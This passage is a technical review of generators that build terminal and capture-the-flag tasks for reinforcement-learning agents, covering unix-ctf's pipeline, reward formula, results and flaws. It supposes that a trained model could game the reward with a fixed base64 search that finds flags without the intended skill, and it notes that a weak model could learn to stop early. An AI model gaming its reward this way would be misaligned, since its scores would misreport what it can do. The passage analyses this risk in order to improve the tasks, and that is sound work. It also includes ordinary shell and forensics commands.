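A model that starts with the hardest versions will fail every attempt and learn nothing under GRPO. The scheduler therefore begins with the earliest generation of each task. The model makes eight attempts at a version and moves on only if at least seven succeed. Over the first 50 training steps, this order produced more groups with both successes and failures than a random order did. However, a defective version that the model can't solve would block all later generations of that task.

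The method therefore creates tasks independently of the trained model, but its scheduling depends on that model. It also relies on another model to choose the starting tasks. The team collected 47,678 public environments and kept 127. Each needed a working reference solution and had to pass a quality review, and Opus 5 had to succeed in no more than four of eight attempts and take at least 30 turns on average. Because these criteria selected for difficulty as well as quality, the rejected environments were not necessarily defective. Newly generated tasks brought the starting set to 500.

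The team trained two Qwen3.6 models for 200 steps and compared their method with co-evolution and with merging several difficult tasks into one. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks for all three methods, and each method had the same number of environments. The best scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were:

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merged tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
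| Environment Evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Environment Evolution improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points. These gains use peak scores from testing on the benchmark itself every ten steps, which inflates them somewhat, but all three methods were scored this way. A lead of nearly nine points or more is unlikely to come from this inflation alone, though it could come partly from the scheduler rather than the tasks. Environment Evolution also does not report results from training on the 500 starting tasks alone, so it is unclear how much the later generations added.

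TMAX-13K, by contrast, barely improved Qwen3.6-27B. This suggests that a model that gains little from ordinary tasks can still learn from harder ones. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The Tencent team used a different agent program and allowed four hours per test task, and they measured about 57% for the 27B model before training, while Ivison and colleagues measured 43.6%.

### Recursive Synthesis

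In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea on a much larger scale. They started with 639 tasks and produced 37,484 over fifteen rounds, at about five cents each, using accepted tasks from one round as material for the next. A model first extends the reference solution, then updates the tests and instructions to match. The pipeline accepts a task only if the solution passes the tests in a fresh container and every tested requirement is in the instructions or can be discovered from the files. It also rejects trivial changes and instructions of more than 180 words. From the first round to the last, the median solution grew from 67 lines to 374, and the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts fell from 90% to 2.5%. Reinforcement learning on the tasks raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 41.2%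 to 49.4%.

In one family of tasks, the agent originally had to compare two pairs of data files and save the results in three formats, which took a ten-line script. By round five, it also had to find and repair errors in the list of comparisons. By round fifteen, it had to correct the data files, regenerate every report and pass the project's tests, and the solution was 347 lines long.

The acceptance rules still let many flawed tasks through. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit in which a language model accepted 5,902 tasks, rated 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847 for reasons including hidden requirements and weak tests. The falling success rates may therefore partly reflect unfair tasks. After repairing instructions and auditing again, Yang and colleagues trained a 122B model on 15,000 selected tasks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

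### What tasks gain and inherit from their starting systems

Li and colleagues tested whether building on existing work helps. In a three-round pilot, 41.8% of candidates passed validation when the model wrote the instructions first and started every round from the original tasks. Writing the solution first raised this to 65.9%, and combining that with building on the previous round's accepted tasks raised it to 74.1%. Having a working solution also means that a task can enter the collection without a solver completing it first, so the solver's ability no longer limits difficulty as it did in Endless Terminals.

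A realistic starting system doesn't guarantee a realistic task. The projects in CLI-Gym are real, but in one task the fault is 24 zeros written into the headers of two libraries, which few users will ever encounter. The starting tasks for Recursive Synthesis are more likely to be realistic because they come from *TerminalWorld*, which drew on recordings of people using terminals.

TerminalWorld leaves out full-screen programs such as text editors, so its tasks are not a natural starting point for practising with them. The mix of subjects also changed little over the fifteen rounds. System administration fell from 13.6% of the starting tasks to 11.2% of the last round, and the few machine-learning tasks disappeared. Recursive Synthesis can make its tasks much longer and harder, but a collection with more emphasis on the operating system would probably need different starting tasks.

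## unix-ctf: how the task library is made

CLI-Gym and Recursive Synthesis start from systems or tasks that already work, so a language model has less to invent. unix-ctf also leaves the model less to invent, by using the same container and grader for every task. The model writes only the commands that hide a flag and the commands that recover it. Bradway and colleagues built a library of 155 hiding techniques this way, each meant to require one feature of the shell, the operating system or a file format. An automatic test runs every recovery script to confirm that each task can be solved, so no solver such as o3 is needed. The test gives much less assurance that an agent needs the intended feature, and some of the published examples have easier solutions.

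### The five stages

1. Claude Opus 4.7 works in a new container made from ctf-base, a ready-made Ubuntu image with standard tools. It receives a target technique and uses it to hide a flag, typing commands for up to ten turns. It also proposes a command that recovers the flag.
2. In the same container, a program searches the disk for the flag as plain text and runs the proposed command. The attempt passes only if the search finds nothing and the command prints the flag.
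3. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrites the session as two scripts, without running anything. The plant script takes a directory and a flag as inputs and hides the flag. The recovery script takes only the directory.
4. A program runs both scripts with a fresh directory and a new flag, then repeats the search and the recovery.
5. Another program removes near-duplicate scripts, preferring to keep short ones that need few extra tools.

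The tests in stages 2 and 4 form the two-way check, which the paper calls a bidirectional contract. A plain-text search must not find the flag, and the recovery script must find it in a fresh directory. Stage 4 mainly catches scripts in which Haiku hardcoded the original flag or directory. Such scripts would work only in the container where Opus hid the flag.

Because Opus works in a live container, it can read error messages and change its approach, and the scripts describe something that has already worked. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this order of work with evidence from another generator. It compared several ways of producing more ordinary terminal tasks from the same 100 inputs. When a model wrote the solution before the tests, 46.5% of the tasks that reached validation passed without repairs, compared with 24.2% when it wrote the tests first.

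On the latest run that Bradway and colleagues report, 750 attempts went through the stages as follows:

| Stage | Remaining | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opus hides a flag | 712 | 38 |
| 2. First check | 700 | 12 |
| 3. Haiku writes the scripts | 693 | 7 |
| 4. Rerun with a new flag and directory | 656 | 37 |
| 5. Removal of near-duplicates | 441 | 215 |

The 441 remaining variants belong to 155 techniques, about a third of which have only one variant.

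The last stage compares scripts using a similarity score from Python's standard library. If two scripts have $T$ characters in total and $M$ characters match, the score is $2M/T$. For example, two 200-character scripts with 170 matching characters score 2 × 170 / 400 = 0.85. The threshold is 0.85, so this stage keeps only one of them.

This is a rough measure of variety. Two scripts can look distinct because their decoy text differs, even if the same command recovers both flags. The program also appears to compare scripts only within a technique, so it can keep similar tasks that are listed under different techniques. For example, `awk_field`, `cut_field` and `csv_awk` all seem, from their names, to involve extracting one column from a line of text.

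The library also depends on what Opus knows. Bradway and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks will not include techniques the model knows poorly.

### The sixteen families

After building the library, the researchers sorted the techniques into sixteen families:

| Family | Techniques (approx.) | Example of a hiding place |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 22 | A comment in the file that controls administrator rights |
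| Text tools | 22 | One column of a text file |
| Text encodings and ciphers | 16 | Text in a Caesar cipher |
| File-system metadata | 12 | An extended attribute |
| Processes and communication | 12 | A named pipe between two programs |
| Databases and stored data | 12 | Binary data in an SQLite database |
| Compression and archives | 10 | A password-protected ZIP file |
| Cryptography and certificates | 9 | A custom field in an X.509 certificate |
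| Program files | 8 | The build ID of a program |
| Invisible text | 6 | A pattern of spaces and tabs |
| Logs | 6 | An entry in the system log |
| Users and accounts | 6 | The details field of `/etc/passwd` |
| File-name tricks | 5 | A file whose name starts with a dash |
| Shell environment | 5 | A Bash alias |
| Media and network formats | 5 | A comment in a JPEG image |
| Mathematics | 3 | The result of a calculation |

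The counts add up to 159 because some techniques belong to more than one family. The counts may also describe a slightly different version of the library, since about a dozen examples in the paper's table of families, including Morse code and Python's pickle format, do not appear in its full list of techniques.

### Checking the extended attribute

The extended-attribute technique stores a base64 copy of the flag in the attribute `user.secret` of a file called `decoy.txt`. With an invented flag and directory, the stage 4 check on its scripts would look like this:

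```
$ ./plant.sh /srv 'flag{7c20e4b19d5fa836}'
$ grep -rF 'flag{7c20e4b19d5fa836}' /srv
$ ./recovery.sh /srv
flag{7c20e4b19d5fa836}
```

The search prints nothing and the recovery script prints the flag, so this variant passes.

The recovery script contains the file and attribute names, which an agent would have to discover. The check therefore shows only that the flag can be retrieved once both names are known. This limitation is minor for this technique, since `getfattr -R -d /srv` would reveal them.

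The difference is larger for a technique that uses shared memory. Its plant script encodes the flag in base64, applies ROT13 (which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet), and writes the result to `/dev/shm/.cache_seg_42`. Linux keeps the files in `/dev/shm` in memory, and many searches skip everything under `/dev`. An agent has to find the hidden file there and reverse both encodings.

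This script also ignores the directory it receives and always uses the same path. The library has only one variant of the technique, so a model trained on it could memorise the path and print that file every time. The extended-attribute example varies the flag and the directory but keeps the names `decoy.txt` and `user.secret`.

### A file from 1969

Another technique marks the right file with an impossible date. Unix systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, so an earlier date is a negative number. In lightly simplified form, the plant script is:

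```
mkdir -p "$dir/data"
for i in {1..10}; do echo "random log entry $i" > "$dir/data/log_$i.txt"; done
echo -n "$flag" | base64 > "$dir/data/note.txt"
touch -d '1969-06-15 12:00:00' "$dir/data/note.txt"
```

The second line creates ten decoys, each with one line of text. The third writes the flag, in base64, to an eleventh file. The last sets that file's modification time to noon on 15 June 1969, which the system records as −17,236,800 seconds if its clock uses Coordinated Universal Time. The recovery script is one line:

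```
find "$dir/data" -type f ! -newermt '1970-01-01' -exec cat {} \; | base64 -d
```

The option `-newermt` selects files modified after a given date, and the exclamation mark reverses the selection. Only `note.txt` is old enough, so `find` passes its contents to `base64`, which decodes the flag.

Bradway and colleagues say that a listing sorted by time shows eleven similar files and that the negative timestamp distinguishes the right one. But the listing also puts that file last and prints the year 1969 beside it. The file is larger than the others and is the only one called `note.txt` among ten logs. An agent could also ignore these clues and print every file, which would produce ten lines about random log entries and one line of base64.

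### The base64 shortcut

Because of how base64 works, a single search can find this flag even if the agent doesn't know which directory to look in. The paper does not discuss this shortcut.

Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, each representing six bits. Every unix-ctf flag starts with `flag{`. The first three characters, `fla`, always become `Zmxh`, and the sixteen bits in `g{` determine the next two encoded characters, `Z3`. Every flag encoded from its first character therefore begins with `ZmxhZ3`, and the character after that depends partly on the rest of the flag. An agent can skip this arithmetic by running `echo -n 'flag{' | base64`, which prints `ZmxhZ3s=`.

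With the same invented flag, the agent could solve the timestamp task like this:

```
$ grep -rhoE 'ZmxhZ3[A-Za-z0-9+/=]+' /srv | base64 -d
flag{7c20e4b19d5fa836}
```

The command uses no information about dates. In a finished task, the generator picks the target directory from a short list (`/home/user/`, `/var/tmp/`, `/opt/app/`, `/srv/` and `/tmp/`), so the agent could search all of them at once. The two-way check doesn't detect the problem because it searches only for the unencoded flag.

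The paper describes eight cases in detail, six as worked examples and two as sessions in which Haiku found a flag. The same search would have these results:

| Hiding place | Would a search for `ZmxhZ3` find it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File dated 1969 | Yes | Base64 text in an ordinary file |
| Account details | Yes | Base64 text in `/etc/passwd` |
| Mail header | Yes | Base64 text in a mailbox file |
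| Extended attribute | No | `grep` does not read attributes |
| Shared memory | No | ROT13 changes the pattern to `MzkuM3` |
| X.509 certificate | Sometimes | The pattern depends on the flag's position |
| Directory names | No | No file contains the flag |
| Build ID of a program | No | The printed script does not use base64 |

For the account details and the mail header, the agent would also have to search `/etc` and `/var/mail`.

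The certificate is a borderline case. The file encodes its data, including the flag, in base64, so the encoded text contains `ZmxhZ3`, `YWd7` or `bGFne`, depending on where the flag falls in the groups of three bytes. An agent that searched for all three patterns would usually find the right file without knowing anything about certificates, although a line break in the middle of a pattern could hide the match. The agent would still have to decode the file.

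The shortcut also fails if the flag is encrypted, and usually if it is compressed. It can't find a flag that exists only in a running process or a network connection. Nobody outside the project can count how many of the 441 variants it solves, because Bradway and colleagues have withheld the library. It solves three of the eight published cases, which suggests that the problem isn't rare, but those eight are not a random sample.

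The shortcut matters more for training than for a one-off test, because reinforcement learning rewards any method that finds the flag. A model could learn to search for a few fixed patterns across many techniques and get credit for knowledge it doesn't have. There is no direct evidence that any model has done this. In both published sessions, Haiku went to the right part of the system and recognised the encoded text.

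The simplest fix would be to have the plain-text search also look for common encodings of the flag. That would reject the timestamp script, but a small change could make the script a real test of timestamps. If each of the ten decoys contained a false flag in base64, a search would find eleven candidates, and only the date would identify the right one.

### Examples that do not match their descriptions

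The two-way check does not test whether a script uses the technique it is supposed to use. In two of the six worked examples, the printed code does not match the technique.

One task hides the flag in a program's build ID, a number that identifies an exact compiled version. The script copies `ls` and replaces the copy's build ID. An agent is supposed to print the new ID with `readelf -n` and convert it to text. According to the paper, `strings`, which prints readable text from a binary file, shows nothing because the flag is stored as hexadecimal digits.

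The printed script converts the flag to hexadecimal, but a few lines later it converts it back and writes the original bytes into the program. Running `strings` on that program would show the flag, so the search in stage 2 or stage 4 would reject the script. According to the paper, this version is abbreviated, so the full one may contain a step that fixes the problem. If it doesn't, the published code is not the code that passed the check.

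The other mismatch is `whiteout_overlay`, whose name refers to how containers delete files. If a user deletes a file that came with the read-only image, the system puts a marker called a whiteout in the container's writable layer to hide it. The technique uses neither overlays nor whiteouts. It creates one directory for each character of the flag and puts an invisible character, the zero-width space, on both sides of it. The start of the listing looks like this:

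```
data_00_fend
data_01_lend
data_02_aend
data_03_gend
data_04_{end
```

The directories are numbered in order, and the letters in their names spell out the flag, so an agent could solve this task by reading down the list. The paper suggests that an agent must notice the invisible characters and strip them out, but those characters don't hide the letters. The plain-text search finds nothing because no single name contains the whole flag.

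Bradway and colleagues argue that earlier generators check whether a task is solvable but not whether it is trivial. This is too harsh on Endless Terminals, which requires the final tests to fail before the agent has done anything. *CLI-Universe* also keeps a task only if an agent given a hint about the solution succeeds and an agent without the hint fails. This filter depends on the strength of the agent, but it tests difficulty more directly than a search for plain text does. unix-ctf could use a version that takes less compute, running a fixed set of general searches on every variant and discarding those whose flags the searches find.

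### The yield comparison

The main advantage Bradway and colleagues claim for their pipeline is that it wastes fewer attempts. It produced working script pairs in 656 of 750 attempts (87.5%), while their reproduction of Endless Terminals succeeded in 21 of 120 (17.5%). They attribute the fivefold difference to their fixed container and the two-way check.

The two-way check can't have raised the yield, because a filter only removes attempts, and this one removed very few (12 in stage 2 and 37 in stage 4). The yield must have risen because the model had an easier job or because the test of success was easier to pass.

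Their breakdown of failures in the reproduction supports the idea of an easier job. They report that 71.7% of failures happened during container building or test validation, and 10.8% while the model was writing the task. These figures and the 17.5% success rate add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all attempts rather than of failures. On that reading, 86 of the 99 failures (87%) involved the container or the tests, so the researchers' case is stronger than they state.

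Other projects have nevertheless had much more success at generating whole containers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes generating thousands of terminal environments, which a second agent inspected and corrected, and reports "Docker construction accuracy exceeding 90%". That figure measures only whether the images build, not whether the tasks are valid, so it isn't directly comparable with 87.5%. But it shows that building containers need not be a major source of failure if the pipeline repairs its mistakes.

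Shi and colleagues provide a better comparison because they followed their tasks to the end:

| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting ideas | 7,852 |
| Container worked at the first attempt | 6,630 |
| Container worked after repairs | 7,504 |
| Task entered validation | 7,446 |
| Task was valid at the first attempt | 2,856 |
| Task was valid after repairs | 6,078 |

Overall, 77% of the starting ideas became valid tasks, each with a container that built, tests that failed at the start and a reference solution that passed. That yield is not far below unix-ctf's 87.5%, even though these tasks average 22.8 tests each and a unix-ctf task needs only a flag. Without repairs to the finished tasks, the yield would have been 36%.

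These numbers also suggest that the capture-the-flag format may explain more of unix-ctf's high yield than the shared container does. About 84% of Shi and colleagues' containers worked on the first attempt, but only 38% of the tasks that entered validation passed immediately. Getting the instructions, solution and tests to agree was harder than building the container. unix-ctf largely avoids that problem because a flag needs no custom tests.

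The comparison with Endless Terminals has other weaknesses. Bradway and colleagues describe it as a single-shot generator, but Gandhi and colleagues gave the model up to three rounds to correct a failed container. The unix-ctf paper doesn't say whether the reproduction included these repairs. Opus, by contrast, had up to ten turns in a live container to get each technique working. The paper also says both pipelines went through the same checks, but doesn't explain how a search for a hidden flag would apply to an ordinary task such as summarising a log.

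A pipeline may also do worse when researchers with a competing method reproduce it. Shi and colleagues adapted TerminalWorld's method to start from written descriptions of agent skills instead of terminal recordings. The adapted version produced valid tasks in 27.8% of attempts, compared with 70.0% for their own method on the same 500 inputs. They kept TerminalWorld's prompts and logic where possible, but the change of starting material alone could have lowered its success rate.

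A high yield isn't always desirable. *CLI-Universe* keeps only 33.6% of its candidates, partly because it discards tasks that an agent can solve without a hint. Keeping those tasks would raise the yield but make the collection easier. The unix-ctf yield includes the 215 near-duplicates that stage 5 removed. Distinct variants amount to 59% of the attempts, and distinct techniques to 21%. *Endless Terminals* did not remove near-duplicates from its tasks, so it has no equivalent figure.

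The shared image was not a new idea either. *InterCode* (2023) put its capture-the-flag puzzles on one standard Ubuntu machine, and Terminal-Task-Gen used nine shared images. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which builds environments for programming tasks, adopted ready-made images for many versions of Python after a pilot study in which downloads often timed out and the system kept rebuilding parts that had not changed. unix-ctf differs in how little it leaves for the model to write. *Meta-Task* (2026) later applied the same principle less strictly, giving an agent a complete set of placeholder files to fill in and one good task as an example.

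### The quality audit

Bradway and colleagues also compared the quality of the tasks. Three language models from different companies, gpt-5.4-nano, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.5, rated 439 unix-ctf variants and the 120 tasks from the Endless Terminals reproduction on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers left out Claude models because Claude had helped to write the unix-ctf tasks. The average ratings were:

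| Quality | unix-ctf | Endless Terminals reproduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from format rules | 4.42 | 1.07 | 3.35 |
| Richness of the starting system | 4.74 | 1.81 | 2.93 |
| Need for investigation | 3.05 | 1.12 | 1.93 |
| Non-trivial solution | 3.45 | 2.54 | 0.90 |
| Variety of tools | 3.44 | 2.85 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 3.82 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

Every unix-ctf variant had already passed the two-way check, but the 120 Endless Terminals tasks were raw output, most of which had failed. A fair comparison would use finished tasks from both sets, and Gandhi and colleagues have published thousands of finished Endless Terminals tasks.

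The rubric also favours features that unix-ctf was built to have. A task earns the top rating for a non-trivial solution only if it requires unusual knowledge of the operating system or a file format. The rubric's examples include extended attributes, sections of program files, sparse files, signals and the internals of X.509 certificates, all of which correspond to techniques in the library. The length of the solution is irrelevant under the rubric, so a long, difficult data-processing task that used only familiar tools would rate lower than a task solved by a one-line command that reads an extended attribute.

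Similarly, the top rating for the starting system mentions "role-dressing", the researchers' term for making a container look like one of seven kinds of server, such as a web server or a mail server. Their generator does this by adding suitable users, settings, logs and command histories. This makes a search more realistic, but the decoration comes from templates and is little evidence of the quality of an individual technique. The timestamp script on its own creates eleven tiny files, which would score near the bottom of the rubric.

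Capture-the-flag tasks are almost automatically free of format rules, because the agent only has to submit the flag. This quality and the richness of the starting system account for about 65% of the total difference between the two sets. The gap is much smaller for non-trivial solutions and variety of tools, the two qualities closest to Unix competence. The rating of 3.05 for investigation is also modest, since a 3 in the rubric means that the instructions hint at where to look but leave the agent to find the exact place.

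The researchers also planned to rate how robust the grading was, but dropped this because the judges could not reliably distinguish a comparison with a random flag from a comparison with an answer that a model had written in advance, unless the rubric's wording gave the result away. Instead, they counted tests that required fixed text. Nearly every Endless Terminals task had such a test and, by design, no unix-ctf task did. This difference is real because a program generates each flag, so the expected answer can't be wrong, though the agent must still reproduce the flag exactly.

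Bradway and colleagues take the correlations between the judges' overall ratings, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, as evidence that all three were measuring the same thing. But they calculated these correlations on both sets together, and every judge rated unix-ctf much higher, which alone would produce a strong correlation. If each judge's ratings within a set had a standard deviation of 0.4 and were unrelated to the other judges' ratings, the judges' actual averages would still produce correlations between 0.78 and 0.82. The published figures therefore show that the judges agreed about which set was better, but they are weak evidence that the judges could tell a good unix-ctf task from a poor one. Separate correlations for the 439 unix-ctf variants would test this directly.

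## unix-ctf: what training on it did

To test whether agents learn from unix-ctf tasks, Bradway and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on them and tested it on hiding techniques kept out of training. The untrained model solved 11.6% of the test tasks. After training it solved 27.6%, or 43.6% if it first learned to imitate successful attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5. On InterCode-CTF, an outside set of 100 security puzzles, the untrained model solved 23, the model trained without imitation solved 32, and the model trained with it solved 23. The researchers conclude that Unix competence is "separable, trainable, and best evaluated directly", but their results support "trainable" much better than "separable".

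### Eight flags in one container

The generator builds a training environment from eight techniques and a seed, in a container started from the shared ctf-base image. It can make the container look like one of seven kinds of machine: a web server, a database server, a mail server, a monitoring server, a network gateway, a developer's computer, or a machine that builds and tests software. A web server, for example, gets nginx configuration files and certificates.

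For each technique, the generator picks a directory, creates a new flag and runs the plant script. It then deletes the script so the agent can't read it, and keeps a list of the flags for grading.

The two-way check tested every script on its own, which doesn't guarantee that a flag can still be recovered when seven other plant scripts also run. For example, if two scripts each installed a list of scheduled jobs for the same user, the second list could replace the first. The generator records whether each plant script ran without an error, but Bradway and colleagues do not mention then rerunning the recovery scripts. A lost flag would do limited harm in training, since the agent could still find the others.

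Each environment uses eight techniques drawn at random from a rotating pool of fifty. After every batch, the scheduler replaces about fifteen techniques in the pool, mostly those the model solves most often, with the ones tried least. About 90 techniques outside the pool were available as replacements. The researchers' figure of about 105 includes 15 they had reserved for testing.

This keeps the model from practising what it has already mastered. But techniques the model can't solve tend to stay in the pool, because they rank last for removal. The pool may therefore get harder as the model improves, which makes the average training reward a poor measure of progress.

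### What a rollout earns

A rollout lasts up to 18 turns. It earns 15 points for each flag and loses one point for each turn and each wrong answer:

$$R = 15F - T - W$$

Here $F$ is the number of flags found, $T$ the number of turns and $W$ the number of wrong answers. An agent that finds three flags, submits two wrong ones and uses all 18 turns earns 45 − 18 − 2 = 25 points. Other rollouts would score as follows:

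| What the agent does | Flags | Turns | Wrong answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds three flags | 3 | 18 | 2 | +25 |
| Finds one quickly and stops | 1 | 6 | 0 | +9 |
| Gives up after one turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Finds one but uses every turn | 1 | 18 | 0 | −3 |
| Searches to the end and finds nothing | 0 | 18 | 0 | −18 |

Giving up after one turn scores better than finding one flag in 18 turns. Another turn is worth taking only if it adds more than one-fifteenth of a flag on average, which is roughly a 7% chance of finding one.

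A weak model may not reach that rate. If it found each of the eight flags 11.6% of the time, it would average 0.93 flags, or about 14 points, while the penalty for a full-length rollout is 18. Training on this reward could therefore lead such a model to stop early before it learns to search well. Bradway and colleagues chose these values without trying others.

### Why eight flags help

The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same environment and learns nothing if all of them get the same reward. With one flag per container, a simple pass/fail reward and an 11.6% success rate, the probability that all eight rollouts in a group fail is

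$$(1 - 0.116)^8 \approx 0.37$$

At least 37% of groups would then be useless, and probably more, because techniques differ in difficulty. If the model never solved half the techniques and solved the rest 23.2% of the time, the average would still be 11.6%, but all eight rollouts would fail in 56% of groups. Identical rewards are much less likely with eight flags in the container.

However, this argument assumes that every failed rollout gets the same reward. Under the unix-ctf formula, a rollout that fails after ten turns scores −10 and one that fails after 18 scores −18. Even with one flag per container, a group in which every rollout failed would usually have varied rewards and stay in the training data.

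GRPO can reinforce stopping one turn earlier as strongly as finding the flag, because its standard formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose seven rollouts score −18 and an eighth stops a turn earlier and scores −17. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures gets under pass/fail scoring.

Eight flags make such groups rarer, and a difference of 15 points per flag then outweighs small differences in turns. This may matter more than avoiding discarded groups. The researchers did not compare different numbers of flags, so the size of either benefit is unknown.

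### The training runs

Bradway and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters, which leave the model's original weights fixed, for 40 batches. Each batch had eight containers with eight rollouts each, so training used 2,560 rollouts in total. Each of the 140 training techniques would have appeared in about 18 containers on average.

The researchers chose Qwen3-8B because it wrote commands in a form their software could read. Three other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had compatibility problems. The researchers present the training as a test of whether models can learn from the tasks, not as the best way to train on them.

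The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B. The direct model started reinforcement learning from the unmodified Qwen3-8B, while the warm-started model first learned to imitate 492 successful Haiku transcripts, in about 92 updates. The researchers describe this supervised step as teaching the format of the tasks, not the skills. They trained each version once, with one random seed, and the two practised the techniques in different orders, so some of the difference between them could be luck.

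### Results on the held-out techniques

The holdout consists of 15 techniques. The researchers tested each one in 15 new containers, with one flag per container and a limit of 18 turns, for a total of 225 trials:

| Model | Solved | Success rate | 95% interval if trials are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 | 11.6% | 8.0% to 16.4% |
| Direct | 62 | 27.6% | 22.1% to 33.7% |
| Warm-started | 98 | 43.6% | 37.2% to 50.1% |

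The intervals do not overlap, but they are too narrow because the trials are not independent. The 15 techniques have only 50 variants in total. Five techniques have just one variant, so all 15 trials of each use the same pair of scripts with a different flag and, usually, a different directory. An agent that has learned a technique will tend to solve most of the trials that use it, and an agent that hasn't will tend to fail them all.

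Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. When every group has the same number of trials, a simple version of this approach is to calculate the gain for each technique and treat the 15 gains as the data. If their standard deviation is $s$, the standard error of the average gain is

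$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{15}}$$

Bradway and colleagues don't report the gain for each technique, so $s$ is unknown. If $s$ were 30 percentage points, the standard error would be 7.7 points. The warm-started model's gain of 32 points would then have a 95% interval of about 15 to 49, and the direct model's gain of 16 points would have an interval of about −1 to 33. If $s$ were 20 points, the direct model's interval would be about 5 to 27. The larger gain is therefore fairly secure. The smaller one is probably real, but how certain that is depends on how evenly the gain was spread across techniques.

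Only one technique, `timeout_race`, has separate results. In 30 trials, the untrained model solved 8 and the warm-started model solved 20. Successful trials took an average of 5.0 turns, down from 10.5. An earlier run of eight trials had suggested a fivefold improvement, because the untrained model solved only one, but the researchers corrected this to about two and a half times. They report a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance. However, their calculation treats all 30 trials as independent, although the technique has only three variants.

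### How new the held-out techniques were

The researchers argue that success on the holdout requires generalisation across families of techniques. But they removed individual techniques, not whole families, so the model could still practise close relatives of most of them. Judging by the names in the library, the pairs include:

| Held-out technique | Related techniques left in training |
|---|---|
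| `crontab_user` | `cron_job`, `cron_d_file`, `anacrontab_entry` |
| `zstd_compress` | `gzip_file`, `bzip2_file`, `xz_file` |
| `find_inode` | `find_newer`, `find_perm`, `find_size`, `find_user` |
| `sha256_verify` | `md5sum_verify` |
| `ar_archive` | `cpio_archive`, `tar_nested` |
| `gpg_symmetric` | `openssl_enc` |

An agent that can unpack an `xz` file still has to recognise a Zstandard file and use a different command, but it has already learned to look for compressed files and unpack them, which may be most of what the task requires. A few held-out techniques, such as `sparse_file`, do not clearly resemble any technique used in training. A harder test would hold out every compression technique, or every technique that uses scheduled jobs.

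The model could also have improved by learning the base64 shortcut, a search for `ZmxhZ3` that can find flags hidden by several techniques. Training on eight flags at a time makes this shortcut especially useful, since a single command that reveals three flags can lead to 45 points. The search would also find the flag in the published `mail_spool` task, whose technique is in the holdout. Bradway and colleagues could check for this by counting how often the trained models searched for the pattern.

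The warm-started model may also have been trained on solutions to held-out techniques. Its 492 examples came from an earlier run in which Haiku attempted tasks from the library, and the researchers do not say whether they removed the held-out techniques. If the examples were spread evenly across all 155 techniques, about 48 would show solutions to held-out techniques. In one of the two Haiku sessions printed in the paper, Haiku solves a `mail_spool` task. That session comes from what the researchers call a reference run, which may or may not be the run that supplied the examples.

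They also don't report the model's score after the supervised pass alone, so it's unclear how much of the 43.6% came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. Neither problem affects the direct model, so its 16-point gain is the safer estimate of how much reinforcement learning on unix-ctf can improve a model.

### InterCode-CTF

The holdout comes from the same generator as the training tasks, so the researchers also needed an outside test. *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a security competition for high-school students. Two members of that team assembled the set in six hours, solving each puzzle by hand to confirm that it worked and taking an average of three and a half minutes per puzzle.

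One forensics puzzle provides a compressed copy of a disk and the name of a file somewhere on it. In simplified form, and with a shorter name for the disk image, this is how an agent solved it:

```
$ gunzip disk.img.gz
$ mmls disk.img
$ fls -rp -o 2048 disk.img | grep bottom.txt
r/r 18291: root/down-at-the-bottom.txt
$ icat -o 2048 disk.img 18291
```

The first command unpacks the disk image. `mmls` lists its partitions and shows that the Linux one starts at sector 2048. `fls` lists the files in that partition, and `grep` finds the target file's name and inode number, 18291. `icat` then uses that number to print the file, which contains the flag. The puzzle requires knowledge of disks and file systems, but the instructions include the file's name and the set of tools to use.

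GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles in 2023. By December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues had solved 81 of 85 with up to five attempts at each (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*). They left out 15 puzzles, 12 of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. The benchmark is therefore too easy for leading models, but researchers still use it for small ones, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

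Bradway and colleagues kept all 100 puzzles and allowed 20 turns for each:

| Category | Puzzles | Untrained | Direct | Warm-started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 33 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 32 | 23 |

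Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, and binary exploitation means attacking a flaw in a compiled program. For the untrained model, the paper gives the number of cryptography puzzles as 17, which appears to be a misprint for 19.

### Is the rise from 23 to 32 real?

Both trained models solved some puzzles that the untrained model had failed, and failed some that it had solved:

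| Model compared with the untrained one | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 | 17 | 8 | 60 |
| Warm-started | 12 | 11 | 11 | 66 |

Because all the models attempted the same puzzles, the right test is a paired one, which looks only at the puzzles whose outcome changed. For the direct model there were 25. If training had no effect, each would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8, in either direction, is

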